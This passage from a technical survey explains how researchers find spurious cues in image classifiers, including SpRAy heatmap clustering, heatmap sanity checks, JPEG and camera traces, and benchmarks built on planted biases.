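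On some photographs, the network's heatmap highlighted the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector model's highlighted a small copyright tag in the lower left corner. About a fifth of the horse photographs in both the training and test sets had such a tag. Researchers had used the collection for almost a decade without noticing this.

The Fisher vector model no longer recognised the horse in a photograph after the team erased the tag, and it classified a sports car in a meadow as a horse after they pasted the tag onto the picture. They call this reliance on the tag a "Clever Hans" strategy, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading people's body language.

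### Layer-wise relevance propagation

SpRAy's heatmaps come from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). Grad-CAM stops at the last convolutional layer, whereas LRP works backwards from the class score to the individual pixels. At each layer, it divides the relevance of every unit among the units that feed into it, in proportion to their contributions:

*R*_i = Σ_j (*z*_ij / Σ_h *z*_hj) × *R*_j

Here *R*_j is the relevance of unit *j*, *z*_ij is the contribution of unit *i* to unit *j*, and the sum over *h* covers all units that feed into *j*. If a unit has a relevance of 6 and receives contributions of 2 and 1, LRP passes back 4 and 2. The total stays the same from layer to layer, so the pixel values add up to the class score. In practice, researchers use variants of the rule that treat positive and negative contributions differently.

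LRP also works for Fisher vector models, but it has to spread each patch's relevance evenly over the patch's pixels, so the heatmaps are coarser than those of a neural network.

### From heatmaps to strategies

SpRAy handles one class at a time:

1. It computes a heatmap for each image of the class.
2. It shrinks each heatmap to a grid of 20 × 20 cells by adding up the relevance in each cell.
3. It links each heatmap to its *k* nearest neighbours, where *k* is the logarithm of the number of images.
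4. It applies spectral clustering, which looks for groups with many links inside them and few between them.
5. It uses the gaps between eigenvalues to estimate the number of groups, which a person then inspects.

For the fourth step, SpRAy puts the links in a matrix *W*, with a 1 for each linked pair and a 0 for every other pair. The matrix *D* has each heatmap's number of links on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The graph Laplacian is

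*L* = *D* − *W*

*L* has one zero eigenvalue for each completely separate group. For example, six heatmaps in two separate triangles give the eigenvalues 0, 0, 3, 3, 3 and 3. Adding a single link between the triangles changes the eigenvalues to 0, 0.44, 3, 3, 3 and 4.56. Only one is now zero, but the large jump from 0.44 to 3, called the eigenvalue gap or eigengap, still suggests two groups. If the groups overlap heavily, there is no clear gap.

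An ordinary clustering method such as k-means then uses the eigenvectors to assign each heatmap to a group. Lapuschkin and colleagues used a rescaled version of *L* to compare classes of different sizes.

The eigenvalues for the Fisher vector model's horse heatmaps had clear gaps after the third and fourth values. The team identified four strategies. One relied on the horse and rider, one on hurdles and other riding equipment, and two on the copyright tag. The network's heatmaps formed only one connected group. Clustering the photographs by their pixels also produced only one connected group, so this simpler approach would not have revealed the tag.

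Both models found more of the horses in photographs with hurdles, and the heatmaps also helped explain this difference. The network's heatmaps highlighted the horse and the rider's knees, which suggests that the network did not rely on the hurdles. Horses jumping hurdles are often photographed from the front, and that pose was probably easier for the network to recognise.

SpRAy also found a problem in the network that the team had missed when they looked through heatmaps for all 20 classes. In a small cluster of aeroplane photographs, the heatmaps highlighted the top and bottom edges. The network needed square images, so the team had filled the empty space by repeating the pixels at the border. For aeroplanes, this often produced strips of plain blue.

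To check whether the strips mattered, the team tried five other ways of making the images square. All five lowered the average aeroplane score, random noise the most. Plain sky blue lowered it less than cropping or a random colour did. The network had evidently learned to associate a plain border with aeroplanes, though it still relied mainly on the aeroplanes themselves.

### Ranking classes by how well their clusters separate

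A person can compare the eigenvalues for 20 classes, but ImageNet has 1,000. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (Anders, Weber and colleagues, 2020) extended SpRAy with a score that ranks the classes, so that people can inspect the most suspicious ones first.

The score uses Fisher discriminant analysis, which looks for directions along which the clusters' centres are far apart compared with the spread inside each cluster. In one dimension, take the clusters {0, 1} and {9, 10}. The squared distances of the two centres from the overall mean add up to 40.5, and the squared distances of the points from their own centres add up to 1, for a ratio of 40.5. For {0, 4} and {6, 10}, the ratio is only 18/16, or about 1.1. SpRAy computes the separability *R* of several clusterings *C* of the same class and averages them:

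τ = (1/*m*) Σ_C *R*(*C*)

where *m* is the number of clusterings. A high τ means that some images have heatmaps clearly unlike the rest.

Anders and colleagues first tested the score on ten networks trained to recognise handwritten digits. For each network, they coloured 20% of the images of one digit and left the rest white. Heatmaps usually add up the relevance of each pixel's red, green and blue values, but the team kept them separate because the cue was a colour. They then coloured every validation image to see how much each network relied on the cue.

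The score was high for six of the ten digits. For five of these, accuracy fell from 98% or 99% on normal images to below 30% on coloured ones. The score was near zero for the digit 8, even though that network often mistook other coloured digits for an 8. SpRAy therefore found most of the learned biases but missed at least one.

On ImageNet, the team checked the 20 classes with the highest scores, the 20 with the lowest and 63 chosen at random, and judged whether each contained a suspicious cue. The ranking matched their judgement well among the top 20 classes but was close to chance in the other two sets. The score is therefore useful for deciding which classes to check first, but not for ruling classes out, because there were suspicious cues even among the lowest-scoring classes.

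The clusters they inspected included:

| Class | Cue highlighted in the heatmaps |
|---|---|
| Garbage truck | a watermark in the lower left corner |
| Stole | the heads of mannequins |
| Carton | a watermark in Chinese characters, and another in Latin letters |
| Mountain bike | a grey border with a watermark |
| Laptop | nearly identical computer-generated pictures of laptop lids |

A distinct cluster does not show how much a cue matters. When the team added the garbage truck watermark to all the validation images, accuracy barely changed. The cut-out pattern from pictures of jigsaw puzzles had a much larger effect.

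The most distinct cluster may be harmless, so a person still has to decide which clusters are a problem. In the swimming trunks class, the two clusters that contributed most to the score contained good pictures of trunks. The third-ranked of the 32 clusters contained men's bare upper bodies, which the team considered a spurious feature.

Anders and colleagues also tried to find a planted cue without heatmaps. They added a small grey patch to a quarter of the aeroplane images in CIFAR-10, another public collection, and trained a network on them. They looked for outliers along the direction in which the network's internal activations varied most. This separated images with and without the patch no better than chance, with an AUC of 0.50. The network may have relied only weakly on the patch, and the team tried only one simple method, so the result doesn't rule out using embeddings to find such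 a cue.

### Brain outlines in Alzheimer's scans

*Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification* (Tinauer, Sackl et al., 2025) used SpRAy and other tests to study skull-stripping, a common preparation step that removes everything except the brain from an MRI scan. Skull-stripping usually makes Alzheimer's classifiers more accurate. The team suspected that it also creates an artificial edge that the classifiers use.

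From the Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative (ADNI), a widely used research collection, the researchers selected 990 scans from 159 patients with Alzheimer's disease and 990 from 201 healthy people of similar age and sex. They trained the same type of network on eight versions of the scans: with and without skull-stripping, and either in the original grey levels or converted to black and white at one of three brightness thresholds. A black-and-white scan shows shapes but no differences in texture between grey and white matter. For each version, they trained up to 30 networks, using ten ways of dividing the data and three random starting points.

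The team also tested the networks on 759 scans from their own hospital's studies. These are the average AUCs:

| Version of the scan | Whole head, ADNI | Whole head, local | Skull-stripped, ADNI | Skull-stripped, local |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original grey levels | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.73 |
| Black and white, 13.75% threshold | 0.63 | 0.53 | 0.78 | 0.58 |
| Black and white, 27.5% threshold | 0.73 | 0.53 | 0.80 | 0.53 |
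| Black and white, 41.25% threshold | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.82 | 0.68 |

On the ADNI scans, skull-stripping raised the AUC from 0.71 to 0.82, and removing the grey levels afterwards made little difference. At the lowest threshold, most of the brain became a solid shape, but the AUC was still 0.78.

This shows that shape is enough for a good result, but not that the network trained on the original grey levels also relied on it. The heatmaps provide some evidence that it did. After skull-stripping, most of the relevance lay along the edge of the brain. The average heatmap correlation between the networks trained with and without grey levels was 0.51 to 0.58, depending on the threshold. Heatmaps from whole-head scans had correlations of only 0.08 to 0.23 with the same reference.

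To apply SpRAy, the team reduced the heatmaps to a resolution of 2 mm, grouped them by spectral clustering and used the eigenvalue gap to choose the clusters. They used the clustering to compare what the networks had learned and to examine misclassified scans, but they based their main argument on the accuracy figures and the average heatmaps.

Whether the brain's outline is a spurious feature is debatable. Alzheimer's disease shrinks the brain, so its size and shape contain information about the disease. Tinauer and colleagues describe brain volume as a well-established feature, but they are concerned that skull-stripping steers the network towards the outline and away from other signs of disease, and that the outline depends on the software that draws it.

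The local scans partly support this concern. With the original grey levels, skull-stripping barely helped there (0.73 vs. 0.72), and the team found that it had shifted the measured brain volumes relative to those in ADNI. But two of the black-and-white versions without skull-stripping also fell to 0.53, so skull-stripping can't explain all the losses. The local patients and healthy people also came from two separate studies, which could have introduced other differences.

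### Separating shortcut maps from task maps

An ordinary heatmap combines the areas that help with the intended task and those that contain a misleading cue. Achara and colleagues try to separate the two before clustering. Their method compares heatmaps from three models:

- the classifier under test
- a model that predicts the suspected attribute, such as the patient's sex
- a reference classifier trained on data in which that attribute has little or no link with the class.

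This requires group labels. The team needs attribute labels to train the second model, and both attribute and class labels to balance the data for the third. Achara and colleagues suggest first using slice discovery to find suspect attributes.

The method divides each heatmap into a grid and ranks the cells by their average relevance. It then fits a straight line that predicts the tested classifier's ranks from the reference classifier's, and keeps the differences between the actual and predicted ranks. It does the same for the attribute model. If the two sets of differences are correlated, the tested classifier and the attribute model emphasise similar areas in a way that the reference classifier does not explain. The contribution of cell *i* to this correlation is

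*c*_i = *a*_i × *b*_i

Here *a*_i and *b*_i are the differences for the tested classifier and the attribute model, rescaled to mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The positive values form the shortcut map. The method makes the task map by swapping the roles of the reference classifier and the attribute model.

Positive values can be misleading because the shortcut map can highlight an area that neither model ranked as important. A cell's contribution is 3 if both models rank it higher than expected, with differences of 1.5 and 2, but it is also 3 if both rank it lower than expected, with differences of −1.5 and −2.

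Finally, the method joins the two maps for each image and groups the results with k-means or non-negative matrix factorisation. Achara and colleagues normally used factorisation, which allows an image to belong partly to several groups, and set the number of groups to eight.

They tested the method on five datasets with planted correlations, using a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer for each:

| Dataset | Task | Suspected attribute |
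|---|---|---|
| CelebA | blond hair | gender |
| CheXpert | fluid around the lungs | sex |
| Waterbirds | waterbird or landbird | background |
| Camelyon17 | tumour in a tissue sample | hospital |
| ISIC2019 | melanoma or harmless mole | source of the image |

Some of the maps made sense. On CheXpert, the task maps highlighted the lungs, while the shortcut maps highlighted the breast shadow or areas below the lungs. In one CelebA group, the classifier got nine of the ten most typical images wrong. Nine of these ten images showed men and eight showed people with blond hair, so most were bias-conflicting.

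To test whether the groups could predict errors, the team formed them on half the test images and measured each group's error rate. They then scored the other half by group membership. For example, an image that belongs 70% to a group with a 40% error rate and 30% to a group with a 10% error rate scores 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.31. For every dataset and both types of network, the highest-scoring 20% of images contained more than 20% of the errors. This is better than choosing images at random, but a developer with group labels could also find the failing groups by comparing their error rates directly.

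The team then covered an eighth of each image to test whether the highlighted areas mattered. For the Waterbirds ResNet, covering areas from the task maps lowered accuracy by 26.5 percentage points, compared with 8.7 for random areas. Covering areas from the shortcut maps raised accuracy by 1.3 points but slightly widened the gap between the best and worst groups. Covering an eighth of a Waterbirds image may still leave plenty of water visible. Results for the shortcut maps were also mixed on the other datasets. The evidence that the task maps find useful areas is therefore stronger than the evidence that the shortcut maps find harmful ones.

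Changing the network's internal features worked better. The team weakened features in the shortcut areas and strengthened those in the task areas. For the Waterbirds transformer, this reduced the accuracy gap between the best and worst groups from 41.6 to 31.9 points and raised average accuracy by 3.7 points. When the team shuffled the locations in the shortcut map before using it to weaken features, the gap widened by 7.1 points, so location mattered. The method was less effective on some other combinations of dataset and network, and the gap for the CheXpert ResNet hardly changed.

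### Cues that move around the image

SpRAy compares heatmaps cell by cell, so it matches them by position. Suppose each heatmap has all its relevance, a total of 1, in a single cell. If a copyright tag is in the lower left corner of one photograph and the lower right corner of another, the distance between their heatmaps is √2. The first heatmap is just as far from one that highlights a horse in the centre, even though the two tag heatmaps show the same cue. If a tag appeared in a different place in every photograph, its heatmaps might never form a cluster.

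The horse classifier shows a mild version of this problem. Its two tag clusters contained the same cue, but one held upright photographs and the other held wide ones. The tag probably fell in different cells after SpRAy converted all the heatmaps to the same shape. The opposite mistake is also possible, since two unrelated cues in the same corner can produce similar heatmaps.

A coarser grid makes small shifts matter less. Lapuschkin and colleagues got similar results with grids from 5 × 5 to 50 × 50 cells, but the tags in their images were already in fairly consistent positions. Aligning the images also helps. *Identifying Alzheimer's Disease Prediction Strategies of Convolutional Neural Network Classifiers* (2025), by the same team as the skull-stripping study, warped each heatmap to fit a standard brain before clustering, so that each cell always covered the same part of the brain. Alignment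 also suits portraits and chest X-rays, which are already roughly aligned. Birds, moles and tissue samples are harder to align, and Achara and colleagues acknowledge that their grid may work less well for such images.

A third option is to cluster relevance inside the network, where later layers depend less on the exact position and appearance of a cue. Anders and colleagues found the bare upper bodies among the swimming trunks this way. The upper bodies separated best at an intermediate layer, but borders and repeated product pictures separated best at the input. RaVL avoids the dependence on position by comparing the embeddings of image regions regardless of where the regions are.

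*Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* (2022) compared heatmap clustering with a method that divides a network's internal activations into separate components. The component method detected the Chinese watermark on ImageNet cartons better than any of four heatmap clusters. The comparison used k-means instead of SpRAy's spectral clustering, so SpRAy itself might have done better. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) used SpRAy to supply missing group labels and found that it struggled with complex features and very rare groups.

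## What heatmaps reveal and miss

UDIS, ViG-Bias and SpRAy all rely on the assumption that a biased classifier's heatmaps will mark the spurious feature. Researchers have tested this assumption mainly with spurious features they already knew about, because they could then check whether the heatmaps marked the right place.

### Overlap with a known cue

Marani and colleagues tested the assumption on the CelebA hair-colour task before building ViG-Bias on it. The team used the face to represent the spurious feature, gender. The test had three steps:

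1. A segmentation program outlined the hair and the face in each portrait.
2. The team kept the part of each Grad-CAM heatmap with a value of at least 0.7, on a scale from 0 to 1.
3. They measured how much this part overlapped with each outline.

The measure was intersection over union:

IoU = (area inside both regions) / (area inside at least one of them)

On bias-conflicting images, the marked area overlapped more with the face than with the hair, as the team had expected.

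The size of each region also affects this score. Suppose the marked area covers 1,000 pixels, including all 300 pixels of a man's short hair and 700 of the 1,200 pixels of his face. The face gets a higher IoU (700/1,500 = 0.47) than the hair (300/1,000 = 0.30), although the map covers all of the hair and only part of the face. A comparison with an unbiased classifier would have helped, because hair and face are next to each other and Grad-CAM maps are coarse. The team also knew which two regions to measure. A developer looking for an unknown bias would see only the marked area on the face and have to decide whether it was suspicious.

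Small planted cues give clearer results. *Cluster Paths* (2025) put coloured squares on animal pictures. Four heatmap methods placed almost all the relevance inside the square when its colour was linked to the class, but spread the relevance out when it was not.

The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) describes a similar exercise with a white 5 × 5 marker in the top left corner of every training image of a car. Saliency maps show how strongly each pixel affects the class score. On test images with the marker, the highest point of the heatmap fell inside the marker for 100% of Grad-CAM maps and 96% of saliency maps. On images without it, the highest point still fell in the same place for 92% and 56% of maps, respectively. The network had apparently learned to use that corner even when it was unmarked, so a person viewing those heatmaps would have seen nothing unusual in the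 highlighted area. The textbook warns that such tools work "only if you know to check".

### Maps that barely depend on the network

A heatmap can look convincing even if it has little to do with what the network learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed two tests for this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. The first replaces the network's learned weights with random ones, starting at the last layer and working back. The second trains a network on shuffled class labels until it has memorised more than 95% of them. Its accuracy on new images is no better than chance. If a method's heatmaps stay the same in either test, they can't explain what the original network learned.

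Grad-CAM and plain gradient maps changed in both tests. Guided Backprop, which discards negative gradients as it works backwards through the network, produced nearly the same maps after the team randomised the weights. So did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies Guided Backprop's maps by Grad-CAM's. Both methods' maps closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines shapes without a trained network.

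Two other methods had mixed results. One multiplies each pixel's gradient by the pixel's value. The other, Integrated Gradients, adds up gradients between a blank image and the real one, then multiplies in a similar way. After the team had randomised several blocks of layers, a bird was still visible in both kinds of map, but the pattern of positive and negative values no longer matched the original. The multiplication helps explain why the bird remained visible. In a picture of a white digit on a black background, the black pixels have a value of zero, so their relevance is zero whatever the gradient is. The shape of the digit therefore appears in the map even if the network learned nothing about digits.

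A map that passes these tests depends on the network but may still mark the wrong cue. *CASE* (2025) reports that popular heatmap methods, including Grad-CAM, often produce nearly identical maps for different classes on the same image. This matters for UDIS, which computes the heatmap for the class the network wrongly predicted. If the map for the correct class marks the same area, that area doesn't explain the mistake. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) reports that results also varied between detectors and recommends testing each combination of network and method.

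### Searching for an unknown cue

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) asked whether people could use heatmaps to find a cue that nobody had told them about. They planted a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background in one class of hand X-rays, knee X-rays or dog photographs. To check whether a network relied on the cue, they added it to images the network had assigned to other classes. They called the network biased if more than 85% of these images switched to the cue's class, and normal if fewer than 10% did for every cue and class.

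They then compared heatmaps by structural similarity, a measure of how alike two images look. By their rule of thumb, 0.2 to 0.4 is weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 is moderate, and anything above 0.75 is high. The "ideal map" in the table marks only the tag. These are the results for hand X-rays:

| Comparison | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided Backprop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased network and ideal map, tag present | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
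| Normal network and ideal map, tag present | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Biased and normal networks, tag absent | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

The first row shows that the maps marked the tag when the biased network relied on it. But the scores in the second row are not much lower, so the maps also tended to mark the tag when the network ignored it. On dog photographs, the plain gradient maps of the normal network were closer to the ideal map than those of the biased one (0.76 vs. 0.71). A marked tag is therefore weak evidence of bias. Guided Backprop had failed the 2018 tests but had the highest score in the first row, perhaps because a tag has sharp edges.

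The third row represents a developer who has only ordinary images without the tag. With Guided Backprop, the two networks' maps were very similar, so the developer would get little warning. With the other methods, the maps were only weakly similar, but Adebayo and colleagues concluded that they still did not reveal the tag, since a difference alone doesn't show a person what is wrong. None of the methods reliably exposed the blurred background, even on images that contained it. The tests did not include Grad-CAM, which UDIS and ViG-Bias use.

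Misclassified images often lack the cue the classifier relies on, such as the drain in images of collapsed lungs. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) added a patch to training images, and the network then often mistook sheep without the patch for cows. Grad-CAM could not highlight the patch in those sheep images because it wasn't there. The paper's method instead looks for the cue in the training images that influenced the prediction, as InfEmbed does.

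### What people did with the explanations

Adebayo and colleagues also recruited 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model. The participants rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Some had been told about possible spurious cues, and others had not. Besides SmoothGrad heatmaps, the study tested influential training images and TCAV, which measures how strongly a class score depends on a concept that the user has defined with example images. These are the median ratings:

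| What people saw | Normal network, not told | Normal network, told | Biased network, not told | Biased network, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmaps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Only the people who had been warned about the possible cues and saw TCAV results clearly rejected the biased network, and somebody had already chosen the cue as a concept for TCAV to test. Heatmaps lowered the rating from 4 to 3, with or without the warning, so they may have made people slightly more cautious. But people who had been warned and saw only predictions rated the biased network higher than the normal one, so a one-point difference is hard to interpret.

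### Information that people can't see

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that heatmaps may contain evidence of a bias even if people don't notice it. They replaced the human viewer with a classifier that looks at a heatmap and predicts whether it came from a biased network. For each of three planted cues (a square, a stripe or noise over the whole image), they trained 100 biased and 100 unbiased networks to recognise simple shapes. The heatmap classifier learned from 70 of each and was tested on the other 30. Its accuracy with Integrated Gradients maps was as follows, where 50% is chance:

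| Image collection | Square | Stripe | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites (flat shapes) | 80% | 83% | 72% |
| 3dshapes (rendered scenes) | 100% | 99.6% | 98.7% |

On 3dshapes, accuracy was at least 98% even for images without the cue that belonged to a class unrelated to it. Cardozo and colleagues saw no obvious sign of bias in the heatmaps for these images. On dSprites, accuracy for such images was only 59% to 69%.

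This doesn't yet help a developer who suspects that a single classifier is biased. The heatmap classifier needed many networks with the same planted bias as examples, so somebody had to know the cue in advance. The networks also classified simple synthetic shapes, and photographs vary much more. The result does suggest that human viewers do poorly partly because they have trouble reading the maps, so a better way of comparing the maps might reveal more.

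### Differences between heatmap methods

Sun, Koch and Baumgartner (2023), in *Right for the Wrong Reason*, found that the choice of explanation method matters a great deal. They trained classifiers to detect enlarged hearts in CheXpert X-rays and planted one of three cues in 0%, 20%, 50%, 80% or 100% of the positive images. The cues were a hospital tag, bright vertical lines and a slanted obstruction across the lower part of the image. The test images had the same share of cues as the training images, so the AUC rose with the strength of the bias to almost 1, and anyone choosing by AUC alone would have picked the most biased classifier.

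The team considered only images where adding the cue changed the prediction. They measured how much of the cue the map had marked:

sensitivity = (cue pixels among the 10% most relevant pixels) / (all cue pixels)

If a tag covers 400 pixels and 300 of them are among the top 10%, the sensitivity is 0.75. A random map would score about 0.1. The measure puts large cues at a disadvantage because a cue covering a fifth of the image can't score above 0.5.

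Of six methods, SHAP and Attri-Net did best. SHAP estimates how much each patch of the image contributes to the prediction. It was very good at finding the tag but had trouble with the lines, probably because one patch can cover a small tag but not a long, thin line. Attri-Net is a classifier that draws a map for each disease and bases its prediction on that map. Only its maps showed the lines clearly. Grad-CAM and Guided Backprop did poorly, and Guided Backprop's sensitivity was about the same whether or not the classifier relied on the cue.

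Sun and colleagues conclude that SHAP and Attri-Net are suitable for finding spurious features. They did not test whether people would notice the cues, and the score requires knowing where the cue is. A later paper, *Attri-Net* (2024), provides some evidence that people might notice. The method also produces a summary map for each disease. The team planted the text "CXR-ROOM1" in X-rays of enlarged hearts, and it was legible in the summary map for that condition. It also appeared faintly in the map for fluid in the lungs, although the team had not planted it for that condition. The team thinks this happened because the two conditions often occur together.

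### The same place can contain several cues

Even an accurate heatmap shows only where a cue is. If a hair-colour classifier relies on the face, it might be using gender, age, skin tone or make-up, and all of these could produce the same map. The developer would need different data to correct for each one.

The problem is worst when the core and spurious features occupy the same pixels. In the coloured digits described at the start, the strokes contain both colour and shape, so a heatmap could mark the digit whether the network relies on one or the other. A map that marks the heart in an X-ray doesn't show whether the classifier uses the heart's size or the brightness of that area. Such a map could even reassure a developer, because it marks where a doctor would look.

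*How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) points out that when a heatmap correctly marks a spurious feature, a user may think the map is bad because they expected it to mark something else. The user might then switch to another heatmap method and keep the biased classifier. In Adebayo and colleagues' 2018 tests, by contrast, a user's expectations could easily have led them to accept a misleading map. Guided Backprop still marked most of a handwritten digit after the network had learned from shuffled labels, which is what someone would expect to see if the network used the digit’s shape to classify it correctly.

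### Camera and processing traces

Some cues have no particular location. *Invisible Shortcuts* (Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues, 2026) studied traces that cameras and image-processing software leave throughout a picture. JPEG compression, for example, discards some fine detail and colour information. People rarely notice the loss, but a network can learn to use it if pictures of one class tend to have different compression settings from those of another.

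Such links exist in common training data. In a large collection of web images, photographs with captions about football tend to be taken at longer focal lengths than those with captions about plots of land. In ImageNet, the team measured the link between class and JPEG settings with Cramér's V, which runs from 0 for no association to 1 for a perfect one. The value was only 0.047 for the standard version with 1,000 classes and 0.067 for the version with about 21,000. Networks trained on the larger version were more sensitive to these traces, although their training also differed in other ways.

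To test the cause directly, Stojnić and colleagues assigned each ImageNet class one of 22 combinations of JPEG settings. They recompressed a chosen share of the images with their class's settings and the rest with random ones, then trained a ResNet-50. As the share increased, the network became less accurate on the original test images but more accurate on test images that followed the same pattern. It also became more sensitive to resizing and to the make of the camera, although the team had linked neither to the classes.

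To measure sensitivity to JPEG settings, each test image was classified by the labels of its nearest neighbours in the embedding space. In one version, images of the correct class had the same JPEG settings as the test image and all the others had different settings. In the other version, this was reversed. The difference in accuracy between the two versions shows how much the settings affect the result. A similar test for cameras required the network to find a matching picture taken with another type of camera.

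An ordinary ResNet-50 without planted links was only mildly sensitive. The table shows these differences in percentage points, together with two ways of reducing them:

| Training | Accuracy | JPEG | Resizing | Camera type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 78.2% | 2.7 | 4.2 | 3.5 |
| With added colour changes, greyscale and blur | 77.3% | 1.4 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| With an extra layer that hides JPEG settings | 77.2% | 0.8 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
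| Both | 76.5% | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.6 |

The paper did not test heatmaps, but they would probably help little here, as with the brightness differences that ViG-Bias can't detect. If the network detects the trace mainly in detailed areas, the heatmap might highlight the animal or object, as it would for an unbiased network.

Embeddings could be more useful for such a bias. When every image had its class's JPEG settings, the network's embeddings of two classes were almost completely mixed, but images with different settings formed separate groups. A clustering method might find these groups, but a person would probably see nothing in common among the pictures in each one, so the developer would have to compare the files' compression settings or camera data.

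### Auditing recorded attributes

A dataset audit can look for such links before anyone trains a classifier. *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, 2025) describes one called G-AUDIT, developed at Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration. For each attribute recorded with the images, such as the patient's age or the year of the photograph, G-AUDIT measures how much the attribute reveals about the diagnosis and tests whether a network can detect it in the image.

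The first quantity, utility, is the mutual information between the attribute *A* and the class label *Y*:

utility = *H*(*Y*) − *H*(*Y* | *A*)

Here *H* is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. Suppose half of all skin images show cancer, so the uncertainty about the diagnosis is 1 bit. If the share is 90% in one year and 10% in another, and both years have equally many images, knowing the year reduces the uncertainty to 0.47 bits, so the utility is 0.53. G-AUDIT also corrects the utility for chance and for the number of categories.

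To measure the second quantity, detectability, the method trains a network to predict the attribute from the image and calculates the mutual information between its predictions and the true values. If the disease itself affects the image, the method trains a separate network for each diagnosis, because a single network could guess the attribute by recognising the disease. An attribute that scores high on both measures could become a spurious feature.

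The team applied G-AUDIT to ISIC 2019, a collection of 25,331 images of skin lesions:

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Place on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

The three attributes with the highest scores describe the photograph rather than the patient. The network could detect an image's original height and width even though the team resized and cropped all the images to the same format. Drenkow and colleagues suggest that these attributes indicate which camera or clinic an image came from. None of the three has an obvious location in the image that a heatmap could highlight.

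Mathias Unberath, one of the researchers, gave an example in The Jerusalem Post's *New tool detects biases in medical AI data sets, flaws in training*. A cancer clinic and a general skin clinic may use cameras of different quality, and the cancer clinic's pictures often include a ruler. A classifier could learn to associate the camera quality and the ruler with cancer. A heatmap might show the classifier's reliance on the ruler, but probably not on the camera quality.

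The utilities in the table are small, so the team estimated how much harm the attributes could do. They added an easily visible marker to the images, linked it to the diagnosis about as strongly as the real attributes, and trained a classifier. When they reversed the link in the test images, the AUC fell by about 0.2. This is close to a worst case, because the real attributes are harder to detect than the marker and their links to the diagnosis are unlikely to reverse completely in practice.

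G-AUDIT can check only recorded attributes, and like ConceptScope, it examines the data, not a particular classifier. A core feature can also score high, so an expert has to judge whether the attribute is a legitimate sign of the disease. An earlier version, *Data AUDIT* (2023), reliably detected almost invisible planted artefacts, but the team had recorded which images contained them.

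## Measuring methods on planted biases

A developer who runs a slice discovery method on a real classifier can check the slices it returns, but can't tell which ones it missed. Researchers therefore test the methods on planted biases, usually in five steps:

1. They choose a class and an attribute for which every image already has a label.
2. They select or alter the training images so that the attribute and the class usually go together.
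3. They train a classifier and check that it does worse on images that break the link.
4. They give the method the classifier, the images and the class labels, but hide the attribute labels.
5. They use the hidden labels to count how many of the returned images belong to the failing slice.

The third step is necessary because a classifier may ignore the planted link.

Measuring the error rate of the returned slices would be simpler but misleading, as *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* explains. Suppose a classifier recognises 90% of zebras photographed with people. A method that returned only the other 10% would get a perfect score, and a developer might conclude that the classifier never recognises zebras photographed with people.

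### Domino's 1,235 test cases

Eyuboglu and colleagues built a large collection of such tests along with Domino. Each test consists of a dataset, a classifier and at least one labelled slice on which the classifier is at least ten percentage points less accurate. A method forms its slices on one set of images and is scored on another.

The team surveyed published failures and sorted them into three types, which they then reproduced:

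- **Rare slices** are uncommon in training. One hip fracture classifier, for example, did badly on an unusual type of fracture. In the test cases, the slice makes up 1% to 10% of its class.
- **Correlation slices** break a link between the class and another attribute. Some programs that seemed to recognise a person's gender from the iris may have relied on mascara. The planted correlations range from 0.2 to 0.8.
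- **Noisy-label slices** have more wrong labels than other images. Annotators might disagree, for instance, about whether a hot dog is a sandwich. In the test cases, 1% to 30% of the slice's labels are wrong.

To plant a correlation, the team kept a chosen number of images from each combination of class and attribute. For *n* images, the number with both is

*n*_both = *n*_class × *n*_attribute / *n* + α (*n* − 1) *s*_class *s*_attribute

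Here α is the desired correlation, and each *s* is a standard deviation. Suppose half of 10,000 portraits show a necktie and half show glasses, so both standard deviations are 0.5. For a correlation of 0.6, about 4,000 portraits must show both and 4,000 neither, which leaves 1,000 with only a necktie and 1,000 with only glasses. The last two groups form the correlation slice.

The paper leaves out a square root when it defines the standard deviation. The formula as written would give 2,875 portraits with both attributes and a correlation of only 0.15. Anyone rebuilding the test cases should check which version the public code uses.

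The 1,235 test cases are distributed as follows:

| Data | Rare | Correlation | Noisy-label | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 177 | 520 | 287 | 984 |
| Chest X-rays | 15 | 176 | 30 | 221 |
| Recordings of brain activity | 10 | 10 | 10 | 30 |
| Total | 202 | 706 | 327 | 1,235 |

Domino recovered 36% of the slices, and no earlier method recovered more than 23%. The overall figure depends heavily on correlation slices in photographs, which make up 42% of the cases. Rare slices were generally harder to find than the other two types, and weakly planted slices were harder to find than strongly planted ones.

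Yu and colleagues note that in the 886 public cases, all the correlation slices come from CelebA portraits and all the others from ImageNet. A method that does worse on correlation slices may therefore have trouble with portraits rather than with correlations.

### Why some classifiers are simulated

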